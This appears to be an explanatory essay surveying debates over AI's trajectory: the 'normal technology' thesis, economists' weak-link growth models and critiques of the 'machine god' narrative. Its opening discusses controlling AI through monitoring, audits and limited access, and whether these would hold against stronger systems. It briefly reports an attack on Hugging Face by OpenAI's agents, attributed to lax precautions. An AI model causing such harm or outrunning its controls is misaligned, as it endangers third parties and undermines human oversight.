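Most AI safety researchers hope to align AI systems, which means training them to act according to human values. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI without alignment, and that doing so does not look particularly hard. They propose outside safeguards such as audits, constant monitoring and giving each system only the access it needs. They expect such supervision to make up a growing share of people's jobs.

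The AI Futures Project agrees that these measures can work for systems near the human level. It doubts that they would hold against a much more capable opponent, just as a good password stops ordinary criminals but not a determined intelligence agency. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents partly supports each side. Ordinary precautions might have prevented it, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view. But OpenAI, which has as much expertise as almost anyone, did not take enough of those precautions.

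Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that build resilience, a society's ability to withstand shocks and adapt to them. They contrast this with nonproliferation, which tries to keep dangerous AI in the hands of a few companies or governments. Nonproliferation has worked to some extent for nuclear weapons because enriched uranium is hard to get. Kapoor and Narayanan argued in May 2026 that AI has no such bottleneck, and that rival countries can match the best systems within months. A ban would therefore probably fail, leaving society unprepared for the danger.

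Resilience relies on many separate defences. For instance, filtering messages, blocking malicious websites and training staff are more effective against fraudulent emails than trying to build a language model that can't write them. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to protect the free press and fair labour markets, and to make their own decisions faster.

Derek Thompson accepts Kapoor and Narayanan's account of the economy but not of the risks. He thinks AI could develop dangerous abilities that its makers do not foresee, and that governments may have to stop companies from selling some systems. In reply, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that slow diffusion doesn't protect against misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for a large organisation to change its habits. Safety then depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and on whether governments invest in resilience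 in time. Kapoor and Narayanan say governments have been reluctant to make that investment.

### Sceptics who deny the capability

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if AI keeps improving rapidly. They therefore found it strange that interest in the normal technology thesis rose after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and disappointed many users.

The computer scientist Cal Newport makes a much stronger claim in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), arguing that OpenAI and Anthropic can't build superintelligence. He writes that nobody knows how to build it or even whether it is possible, and that if it is, many key innovations are still missing. He doesn't believe larger language models will be enough, and he dismisses recursive self-improvement as an idea futurists have promoted since the 1960s. But he worries about the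 damage companies may cause while chasing superintelligence, and he blames the Hugging Face attack on reckless experiments.

Past claims that AI couldn't do something have often been wrong. In 1996 the chess master David Levy predicted that Kasparov would beat Deep Blue 6–0. Kasparov won that match 4–2 and lost the rematch a year later. Williams recounts that in a 2022 tournament, forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved one in July 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, sketched the next five years of AI progress in 2021 with surprising accuracy. His predictions about AI's effects on society were less accurate, which Narayanan and Kapoor say he has conceded.

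Narayanan has himself underestimated AI. In June 2024 he leaned towards the view that language models can't do much beyond the tasks in their training data, which is hard to reconcile with the proofs of autumn 2026. That mistake does little to weaken the normal technology thesis, which is about what happens after a capability exists. Newport's argument that superintelligence is out of reach is more vulnerable. He published it in September 2026, and within three months AI had produced hundreds of new mathematical results and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. He also doesn't estimate how many innovations are missing or how long they would take. His claim may still prove right, since no current system comes close to superhuman ability in every field.

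### Objections to the slow timetable

Narayanan and Kapoor's critics mostly argue that AI will spread faster than earlier technologies. The AI Futures Project thinks the speed will depend on the boldest users. A hospital may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but in a study the group cites, 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without involving their employers. The group expects the greatest effects to come from AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and start using their own models immediately. Once they had superintelligence, they could use it to help persuade officials to remove other obstacles.

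Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such surveys count many trivial uses, such as transcribing notes. In a 2024 American Medical Association survey, 12 percent of doctors said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent the year before. The figure can therefore be 76 percent or 12 percent, depending on what counts as use.

They give a similar answer to the argument that software spreads faster than electricity. Many of ChatGPT's first 100 million users were just curious, and the next 100 million took roughly another year. They accept that instant access has probably made diffusion slightly faster, because nobody has to wait for a cheap computer or a telephone line, but people and organisations still need time to change how they work. The number of people using AI has since passed a billion, so growth continued beyond those curious early users. However, the number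 of users is weak evidence of how much their work has changed.

A more serious challenge comes from AI that could learn a job as a capable new employee does. Such a system could fit into an existing role, so a company would not have to reorganise itself around it. The *Asterisk* statement calls such AI "strong AGI", and Narayanan and Kapoor agree that it would not be a normal technology if it arrived within a decade. They don't expect it to, because they think AI can acquire such flexibility only through long experience in the real world. The AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and concludes that today's AI is slow to learn from experience only because its methods are inefficient. Much of the dispute about diffusion therefore depends on whether researchers can improve those methods.

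Other critics doubt that anyone could prove the thesis wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor write that many readers find it "almost tautological", and that a new breakthrough should not make people more sceptical of it. The AI Futures Project could not get them to commit to dates. But they have said that strong AGI within ten years would mean their view had failed, and that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. A surge in productivity within a few years of a major advance would also contradict them. They are working on a way to detect when AI agents become capable enough to have large effects, which could give earlier warning than economic statistics.

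The word "normal" is itself disputed. Mounk told Narayanan that a change on the scale of electricity still sounded rather abnormal, and Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) objected that AI is far harder to understand than earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor say that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but it would not have made clear that they opposed the idea of superintelligence.

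*AI is Not Normal Technology* raises a deeper problem with the comparison. Earlier technologies helped people think, while AI increasingly does the thinking itself, so its effects could be slow and still be unprecedented. Electricity destroyed some jobs and created others for people to do, but sufficiently general AI could do the new jobs too.

Williams is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, but he thinks their best arguments concern only the speed and scale of change, not its direction, and he finds none of them conclusive. Although he starts from the principle that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, he thinks sceptics must take seriously the possibility that they are wrong, and that governments should take it into account.

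In the *Asterisk* statement, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, as the industrial revolution automated most physical ones, but they expect people to keep control of AI and decide how to use it. They decline to plan for what might come after that, because people at the start of the industrial revolution could not usefully have planned for computers. The AI Futures Project answers that a danger 50 years away can still deserve attention now. For example, doctors who prescribed antibiotics too freely decades ago helped create the resistant bacteria that hospitals struggle with today.

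## Why economists expect bottlenecks to limit growth

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy slowly because people and organisations are slow to change their habits. Many economists also doubt that the change will be quick, but for a reason that would hold even if every company adopted AI overnight. Producing almost anything takes many tasks, and the ones AI can't do limit the value of the ones it can. The economists who developed this argument accept that growth could become extraordinarily fast if machines could do everything, but they disagree with the optimists about how soon that will happen.

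American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, which doubles it every 35 years. Explosive growth means 20 to 30 percent a year or more. At 25 percent, income would double roughly every three years. Dario Amodei has suggested that AI could push growth to 10 to 15 percent a year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner has suggested that the coming decade could see 30 percent or more (both cited by the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, 2026).

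### How full automation could make growth explode

Output requires both capital (such as machines, buildings and software) and labour. A bakery with one baker will make more bread if it buys a second oven, but a tenth oven will add almost nothing. Economists call this diminishing returns, and it stops countries from growing very fast just by investing. If robots could do the baker's work, the bakery could buy one with each new oven, and each oven would add as much bread as the last. The bakery could then spend the proceeds on more ovens and robots without being slowed by a shortage of bakers.

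Even if machines did all the work, growth would explode only if the machines kept getting better. Suppose an economy has capital worth two and a half years of output, invests a fifth of its output, and loses 5 percent of its capital to wear each year. Its yearly output is 40 percent of its capital, so investment adds 8 percent to its capital each year. If machines replaced all labour, this economy would grow by 3 percent a year after wear. With machines twice as productive it would grow by 11 percent, and with machines four times as productive by 27 percent.

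Better machines come from research, which AI might also automate. Growth theorists usually assume that ideas become harder to find, so the world needs ever more researchers to keep progress steady. The human population grows slowly, but an economy could add AI researchers by building more computers. Their ideas would improve the machines, and the extra output would pay for more research. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, found that growth could explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas.

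Tom Davidson explored this possibility in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, then at the research group Epoch AI, argued that growth would rise about tenfold if AI replaced human labour, according to Verkkouutiset's *Tekoäly törmää Suomen julkiseen sektoriin*. More recently, in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson and three co-authors studied two kinds of feedback. In the first, progress in one field of research speeds up progress in another. For example, better AI helps design better chips, which help train better AI. In the second, higher economic output pays for more research. Together, they can outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Whether feedback within AI research alone is strong enough to keep accelerating progress is a separate question.

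### Weak links

Aghion and his co-authors also gave the main reason for doubt. In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol noticed that a string quartet takes as many musicians and minutes to perform as it did when the composer wrote it. As factories become more productive, live music becomes more expensive by comparison. Aghion and his co-authors suggest that growth may likewise be limited by what is "essential and yet hard to improve", however good people become at everything else.

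Charles Jones, one of those co-authors and an economist at Stanford University, calls such tasks weak links. His standard illustration is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made its rubber seals brittle. The quality of the shuttle's other parts could not make up for the seals. Economists express the idea in a formula:

Y = (Σ aᵢYᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Y is total output, Yᵢ is how much of task i gets done, and aᵢ is the weight of that task. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and total output stays finite even if some tasks are done in infinite amounts.

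When σ is 0.5, the formula simplifies to Y = 1/(Σ aᵢ/Yᵢ), which is also the formula for the average speed of a journey. A driver who could cover half the route instantly would arrive in half the usual time, and could arrive sooner only by speeding up on the other half.

Suppose all tasks have equal weight, the weights add up to 1, and workers do one unit of each task, so that output is 1. AI then makes half the tasks free and unlimited. Those tasks drop out of the sum, leaving 1/0.5, so output doubles. The people who used to do them can now move to the remaining tasks, each of which gets twice as much labour. Output becomes 1/(0.5/2), or 4. The same calculation gives much larger numbers as AI takes over more of the tasks:

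| Share of tasks AI does for free | Output if workers stay put | Output if workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 |
| 100% | No limit | No limit |

If workers move to the tasks that remain, automating the first half of tasks multiplies output by 4 and automating the next 40 percent multiplies it by another 25, so most of the gain comes late. If this hundredfold increase took ten years, growth would still average 58 percent a year. Weak links make growth slow only if AI takes a long time to reach most tasks, or if σ is well below 0.5.

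*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) shows that if tasks worth a share s of GDP become free and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)). Jones applies this to software, which makes up about 2 percent of American GDP. With σ at 0.5, infinite software would make Americans only about 2 percent richer. With σ at 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, the gain would be less than 1 percent.

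They also consider AI that does all cognitive work with infinite productivity. Labour earns about two thirds of GDP, and they assume that half of this pays for cognitive work. Even then, GDP would rise by less than a fifth.

These results are small partly because Jones and Tonetti hold everything else fixed, but free software would soon take over tasks that software doesn't do today, and office workers who lost their jobs would look for other work. If they all moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already in them, the formula would give a gain of about 48 percent, more than twice as much. That would still be a one-off gain, equal to about 20 years of growth at the usual 2 percent.

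### The case for a slow acceleration

*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) uses computers to show that weak links have held back growth before. A desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. People are one weak link, because they still have to decide which matrix to invert even though a computer can invert it almost instantly.

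Electricity, antibiotics and the internet did not raise America's long-run growth rate either. Jones suggests that growth might have slowed without them, in which case AI might only keep it at 2 percent for a while longer. He thinks the next 25 to 30 years will probably fall somewhere between that outcome and a dramatic acceleration. In the published essay, he writes that growth could exceed 5 percent a year if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links. Timothy Taylor, managing editor of the journal that published the essay, expects only modest effects for a decade or two. In Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), he points out that AI can't create more land or natural resources.

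Jones expects AI's effects to be large even if they are slow. In a talk in May, he predicted that AI would change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. Anthropic approached him about a job after the essay had reached the proof stage, and he has been an employee there since June 30.

Weak links also help explain why radiologists have kept their jobs and seen their pay rise. Reading scans is only part of their work, and when AI does one part of a job cheaply, the rest can become more valuable. Jones thinks wages can rise even if AI does three quarters of a job. He expects wages to fall when AI does the whole job, as may happen to Uber drivers with self-driving cars.

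### What automation has contributed since 1950

In *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti try to measure how much of past growth came from automation. The National Bureau of Economic Research issued the latest version on November 23, but the numbers here come from the March draft, and Jones and Tonetti described them as preliminary. They examine total factor productivity (TFP), whose growth is the part of output growth that more labour and capital don't explain. TFP in American private business grew by 1.2 percent a year between 1950 and 2023.

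To explain this growth, they needed to know which tasks machines had taken over and when. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list at least 100 essential tasks for each sector, such as painting the outside of a car. Each task had to have existed in 1950 and be something people could in principle do. They then asked the tool to estimate how much of each task machines did in different years. By its estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023.

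Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines got better at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. Together, improvements in people's abilities and all other sources of TFP growth added roughly nothing, though this excludes the benefits of longer schooling. They doubt that a graduate today is much better at inverting matrices or writing essays without a computer than a graduate was in 1950.

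A company switches from workers to a machine when the two cost the same, so the gain from automation comes only afterwards, as the machine improves faster than the workers would have. Jones and Tonetti estimated how much this has mattered by imagining that after 1950 machines had kept improving at their actual rate but had taken over no new tasks. At least 87 percent of TFP growth would have disappeared. Machines would have become extremely good at a third of the tasks, but further improvement at those tasks would have made little difference, as with infinite software.

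The 87 percent figure depends on uncertain inputs. Lowering σ from 0.3 to 0.1 reduces it to 57 percent, while raising σ to 0.5 increases it to 134 percent, which implies that productivity would have fallen without new automation. The result depends even more on ChatGPT's estimates. If machines took over tasks at only half the estimated rate, their lead over people would shrink from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and Jones and Tonetti give no figure for lost growth in that case. They plan to repeat the measurement many times, but that won't reveal consistent errors in ChatGPT's estimates.

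### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti then used these estimates to simulate the coming decades. In their model, output funds research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks.

The first simulation assumes that AI continues the pattern of the past 70 years. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would have been with steady growth. The second assumes that machines across the whole economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where their lead over people grew by 9.5 points a year. Growth then passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, which is impossible in a real economy, so the equations stop making sense at that point.

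The simulations differ because growth feeds on itself more strongly in the second. Jones and Tonetti measure this feedback with a number, Φ. When total output rises by 1 percent, the extra research and automation it funds eventually raise output per person by Φ percent. In the first simulation Φ is about 0.95, so the feedback gradually fades unless the population keeps growing. In the second it is about 2, so each round of growth sets off a larger one. Even then, the explosion takes about 40 years because the last weak links are slow to disappear.

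Long-run growth depends on those last tasks. Growth explodes if machines can do them all, but if people must always do 3 percent of them, it eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. In the slower simulation, these two futures look identical for the next 75 years, so if the economy follows that path, we won't be able to tell from growth figures which one is coming until about the end of the century.

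The slower simulation's results have changed little between versions. In the January draft, Jones and Tonetti put the gain in income by 2060 at 19 percent, and in May Jones put it at 15 percent. The faster simulation's results have changed more, with growth in 2040 rising from just under 10 percent in the March version to 13 percent in the May version. The faster simulation has also been wrong so far, since it shows the economy growing by more than 4 percent a year from 2020, about twice the actual rate. But a similar acceleration could still begin later.

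### Acemoglu's estimate and the replies to it

In 2024 Daron Acemoglu, who shared that year's Nobel Prize in economics, estimated how much AI would raise TFP over the next ten years. He used Hulten's theorem, as 梁 (2026) explains in *谁想体验一把集体失业？*. Under this theorem, the gain for the whole economy equals the share of tasks that AI affects multiplied by the average saving on those tasks. A saving of 14.4 percent on tasks that make up 4.6 percent of the economy gives 0.144 × 0.046, or 0.66 percent, which is the most Acemoglu expected over the decade. That is less than 0.1 percentage points a year.

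An advantage of this method is that critics have to say which of the two numbers is wrong. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and estimated 0.7 points a year. That adds up to about 7 percent over the decade, which AI could achieve by saving 35 percent on a fifth of all tasks.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) used the same framework but allowed for AI that keeps improving. Merali gave professional tasks to more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, and assigned most of them one of 13 language models. People with AI worked faster and produced better work, and each year of progress in the models cut task time by about 8 percent. Merali estimates that continued progress could raise American productivity by about 20 percent over a decade, or 1.8 percent a year.

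The tasks were short, averaging about 26 minutes. AI raised earnings by $1.58 a minute on analytical tasks but by only $0.34 on tasks that required several steps with other software. However, participants had only a basic chatbot, which today's agents far surpass. Larger models did better work on their own, but people who used them did not produce better work than people with smaller models. Merali concludes that people settle for a certain standard and so limit what they get from the best models.

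The three estimates range from less than 0.1 to almost 2 percentage points a year, a difference that is very important to governments and pension funds. But even the highest would bring total growth to only about 4 percent. All three are based on savings on existing tasks, so they leave out most of what new products and scientific discoveries might add. This omission matters more now that AI can solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for more than a century.

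### What double-digit growth would require

Moll and Imas accept that AI's capabilities are already exploding, but still think growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline, although they stress that the uncertainty is enormous. They recommend first thinking about how rich people will be, then working out the growth rate that implies. An economy that grows by 4.7 percent a year doubles in 15 years. At 16.6 percent, it becomes ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30.

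They show that a textbook growth model can produce explosive growth, but argue that it would take five conditions to bring it about in practice:

- Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things machines produce.
- Customers can afford the extra output, and companies invest enough to make it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain.
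- AI automates research and makes technology advance explosively.

Rapid growth from automation depends on people continuing to spend money on automated goods. If machines make clothes and films almost free, people may spend most of their money on homes in good locations or on care from another person. Clothes and films would then count for little in GDP, however many the machines produce, though GDP may miss some of the benefit people get from them.

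AI optimists dispute the requirement for fast, economy-wide automation most, because they expect AI to remove the human bottlenecks within years. Moll and Imas have bet that American growth per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033. They could win the bet even if growth were far above their own baseline.

### Whether the bottlenecks will last

The calculations depend heavily on σ. If AI made all cognitive work free and nothing else changed, GDP would rise by 14 percent with σ at 0.25 and by 50 percent with σ at 0.5. It would more than triple with σ at 0.75 and could rise without limit with σ at 1.

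Jones and Tonetti have two reasons for choosing a low σ. First, most studies find that companies can't easily replace labour with capital. Estimates of the elasticity of substitution between the two are mostly between 0.3 and 0.7, and they include the effect of machines taking over new tasks, so σ itself should be lower. Second, computers' share of national income fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, even as computing power multiplied. This fits a σ below 1, because an input that becomes abundant without replacing the others earns a smaller share of income.

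This evidence is about machines that could do only certain fixed tasks, and AI may give companies more freedom to rearrange production. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models companies that can hand AI a whole chain of consecutive steps. In the model, a small improvement in AI can bring disproportionately large gains, because the better system may be able to take over an entire chain when its predecessor could do only scattered pieces. Such a jump would be hard to predict from past data.

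A low σ also doesn't guarantee slow growth. In the example with equal tasks, if AI did 90 percent of them for free and workers moved to the rest, output would still rise about eighteenfold with σ at 0.2. So the speed of automation matters as much as σ.

The blogger behind Bayesian Investor predicts that by around 2030 robots will be able to do general work as well as a typical person, and that by 2040 growth will be at least 30 percent a year. If he is right, human labour will no longer be a weak link. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people will probably still do for several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. The blogger thinks that by about 2030 AI will surpass people at any of these tasks that growth depends on.

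In Jones and Tonetti's own model, growth also explodes once machines can do everything, so they and the blogger disagree mainly about when this will happen. The blogger's date depends on the assumption that the rapid progress METR has measured on computer tasks will extend to physical work. But robots have to cope with unfamiliar homes and can injure people when they fail. Jones points out that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after early prototypes competed in a desert race in 2005. The blogger also expects other bottlenecks, such as energy, to limit growth after 2030.

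Another objection is that a model based on the past will predict more of the same. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, before AI had much effect on the economy. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) lists features of AI that their model leaves out. The model has no digital workers whose numbers could grow much faster than the human population. It also treats all ideas alike, so it can't represent AI research that speeds up further AI research. Finally, it assumes each new idea improves machines at every task, whereas real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where the rewards are greatest.

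The missing digital workers are the most serious of these gaps, because the slow improvement of human labour holds growth back in the model. The argument about rewards is weaker, because companies have always had strong reasons to remove bottlenecks and growth still stayed near 2 percent. Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation partly answers the general complaint, since it assumes a sharp break with the past. But it bases the speed of that break on the computer industry, and nobody knows whether AI will be faster or slower.

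### Small failures, large losses

Weak links delay the benefits of AI but can make its harms arrive sooner. *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not* (Neely, 2026) describes how Jones and Tonetti illustrate this difference. In their comparison, a tenfold improvement in tasks worth 1 percent of GDP raises output by less than 1 percent, while a tenfold decline in the same tasks immediately cuts output by 68 percent.

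The formula puts that loss at 68 percent when σ is 0.2, 39 percent when it is 0.3 and 8 percent when it is 0.5. In all three cases, the loss is much larger than the gain. The loss would also shrink if people could switch to other methods. Neely describes how one faulty router in Arkansas led to a nationwide halt to flights in November 2026. Days later, Delta's system for calculating the weight and balance of its aircraft failed. Crews did the calculations by hand and the airline kept flying, though more than 1,000 flights were late. Neely warns that people lose such skills when automation works well for a long time.

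Jones is most concerned about deliberate attacks. An AI that is better than any person at writing software could help a criminal break into the financial system or a virology laboratory long before it made most people noticeably richer. He thinks the United States could easily justify spending a third of 1 percent of its GDP, about $100 billion a year, on making AI safer.

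## Critics of the idea of AI as a god

The economists take the AI companies' predictions seriously and check the numbers. Other critics object to the story behind the predictions, in which a superintelligence of almost unlimited power solves civilisation's main problems. Some see this "machine god" narrative as an old religious hope in technical language. Others see it as an attempt by AI companies to gain authority, or as an excuse to neglect problems that people could tackle now.

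### A familiar story of salvation

The comparison with religion is older than today's chatbots. Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, found three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing in popular books about robotics and AI: alienation from the world, longing for a heavenly new one, and the expectation of purified bodies to live in it. In the AI version, people frustrated by the limits of their bodies will move their minds into machines, where they will think better and, because machines can copy them endlessly, never die.

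The roboticist Hans Moravec, one of the main sources of this vision, argued from 1978 onwards that people would have to upload their minds to keep up with godlike machines. Kurzweil later made the idea famous. Geraci told Broadband Breakfast, for *AI Apocalypse*, that such writers replace God with supposed scientific laws of the cosmos.

Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, extends the comparison to people who fear superintelligence. Thelot divides prophecies of the end of the world into six stages and finds all of them in the AI story:

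| Stage | In religious prophecy | In the AI story |
|---|---|---|
| Soiled state | The world is corrupt | Human bodies and minds are flawed |
| Prophecy | A prophet warns of what is coming | AI will free people from their bodies |
| Tribulation | Famine, war and collapse | Mass unemployment and upheaval |
| Existential risk | Good and evil fight for humanity's survival | A superintelligence with the wrong goals could end humanity |
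| Intervention | A divine figure saves the worthy | A researcher works out how to align the machine |
| Utopia | A kingdom of peace | Abundance, and eternal life as digital minds |

Because of these similarities, Thelot thinks the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of ancient anxieties.

Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in cosmology, applies the comparison to technology billionaires in his book *More Everything Forever* (2025). In the interview *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense* (Hendrix, 2025), he calls their outlook "almost a religious faith". He thinks it gives them moral absolution, because they can believe that what enriches them also saves humanity. It also gives them the hope of escaping every limit, including death.

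The parallels are real, but a prediction can resemble a religious one and still be true. Thelot's account of the fifth stage includes a secular example, in which scientists work out at the last moment how to divert an asteroid. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth, they would warn of destruction and hope for a technical rescue. Their story would fit the pattern well, but the asteroid would still be coming, and a government deciding whether to act would have to check its orbit.

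A better argument relies on the record of past prophecies. In *Engineering Prophecies*, Geraci reasoned in 2018 that no apocalyptic vision had ever come true, so people had little reason to believe the latest ones. Thelot mentions a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predictions of the end of the world. So many failures are a good reason to start out sceptical. But most of the predictions on that list come from religious traditions, and Geraci concedes that Kurzweil and Moravec have a stronger basis for their predictions, because people can measure technical progress.

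Geraci still doubted that the progress would lead where they said. Exponential growth can't continue forever, and he saw a huge gap between godlike machines and the software Kurzweil's team at Google was then building, which suggested short replies to emails. Eight years later, AI has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody has uploaded a mind or built anything godlike, so Geraci may still be right, but the gap has shrunk considerably.

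The science writer John Horgan had a similar experience. In 2008 he debated Kurzweil in front of hundreds of believers and treated their movement as a harmless joke. In *The Singularity Cult*, Horgan (2025) admits that ChatGPT surprised him and says the movement now frightens him. Calling it a cult may have described its members accurately, but it didn't help him foresee what engineers would build.

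Becker also predicts that AGI will not arrive in any meaningful sense, and that companies will simply announce that they have it. He was responding to Altman's early 2025 forecast that AGI would arrive within about four years, so it is too early to know who is right. The religious comparison doesn't support Becker's prediction, which needs evidence about what AI systems can and can't do.

In *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, the political scientist Henry Farrell (2025) admires Becker's book but says that it is about AI as an idea and covers little of the working technology. He compares AI's leaders to the alchemists who persuaded the emperor Rudolf II to fund their search for gold and eternal life. He also suggests that the fantasies may have helped to produce the breakthroughs in AI, by making people willing to spend enormous sums on unproven models. The sociologist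 Max Weber similarly argued that Calvinists' fear of damnation had helped to create modern capitalism.

### Who gains from the prophecy

Some critics focus on how the story affects money and power. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay for the magazine Noema, O'Sullivan argues that predictions of superintelligence are partly self-fulfilling. Executives announce that AGI is coming whether people like it or not. Investors fund it because it seems near, researchers join the companies trying to build it, and governments delay regulation to avoid handicapping their national champions. Other kinds of AI research then lose money and talent.

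O'Sullivan finds the usual forecast, that AGI is 5 to 20 years away, suspiciously convenient, because it is close enough to justify huge investments now but distant enough that nobody has to answer for it yet. He also thinks companies gain authority by warning about extinction, since they can then present themselves as the only ones responsible enough to handle the danger.

His main example is OpenAI's crisis of November 2023. The board tried to dismiss Altman over doubts about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the company's main funder, offered to hire them. Altman returned, and the board members who had opposed him resigned. O'Sullivan concludes that companies set aside the language of saving humanity when it gets in the way of profit. The crisis shows at least that the board could not use its formal power to dismiss Altman.

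In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 percent.

In an October essay for Prospect, the science writer Philip Ball complains that journalists have hardly questioned these claims because they assume that the technology's makers must know best. He quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who wants many other kinds of expertise in the debate, and the policy scholar Jack Stilgoe, who fears that rules written for "a future fantasy" will overlook where power really lies. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, goes further,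 arguing that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators.

Having a stake in a claim is a good reason for others to check it, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. Self-interest also doesn't explain why some people issue these warnings. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about its dangers. Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TechSpot, gave up that work. In his post, which Williamson (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’*, he wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt." Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), don't sell an AI model.

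*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) adds that many academics, politicians and campaigners signed the best-known statement on extinction risk alongside the executives. It also notes that industries such as tobacco and energy have usually played down the dangers of their products.

Some people on both sides of this debate have a stake in it. O'Sullivan notes that wealthy donors have paid for much of the research on AI safety, and one of Swoboda's co-authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development. Becker and Ball also earn money from their writing about AI. These interests are not enough to refute either side's arguments.

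A company's interests are a useful guide to which of its statements need the most checking. Anthropic and OpenAI gain when investors believe that AI will soon cure most diseases, so that promise needs strong outside evidence. They have less to gain from admitting that their products could kill people. But Ball has a point when he says that enthusiasts and doomsayers both advertise the technology's power.

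### Whether the story distracts people

O'Sullivan also thinks talk of superintelligence distracts from the harm AI already does. In Amazon's warehouses, for example, software sets workers' routes, monitors their breaks and dismisses those who fall behind. Hundreds of thousands of people, mostly in poorer countries, look at scenes of violence and abuse to train AI to filter them out.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested part of this claim with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The items about existential threats raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point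 on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which participants still considered more likely. In one experiment they lowered the perceived seriousness of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but a larger experiment found no such effect.

The experiments measured what people thought just after reading a few headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the story could still distort what institutions fund and regulate.

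The evidence from regulation is mixed on whether fear of superintelligence crowds out present concerns. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and job losses, which Swoboda and colleagues take as a sign that politicians had not forgotten present harms. O'Sullivan stresses that the order placed its toughest obligations on developers of the largest models. Both descriptions are accurate. In California, however, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills against deepfakes and other fake content in 2024 and vetoed one about catastrophic risk. He would have been more likely to do the opposite if fear of superintelligence were taking priority.

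O'Sullivan is more convincing about inevitability, though his argument doesn't apply to everyone who warns of superintelligence. People who call for a halt evidently think one is possible. Amodei has called a halt infeasible, but he runs a company that would have to stop.

### Waiting for a miracle

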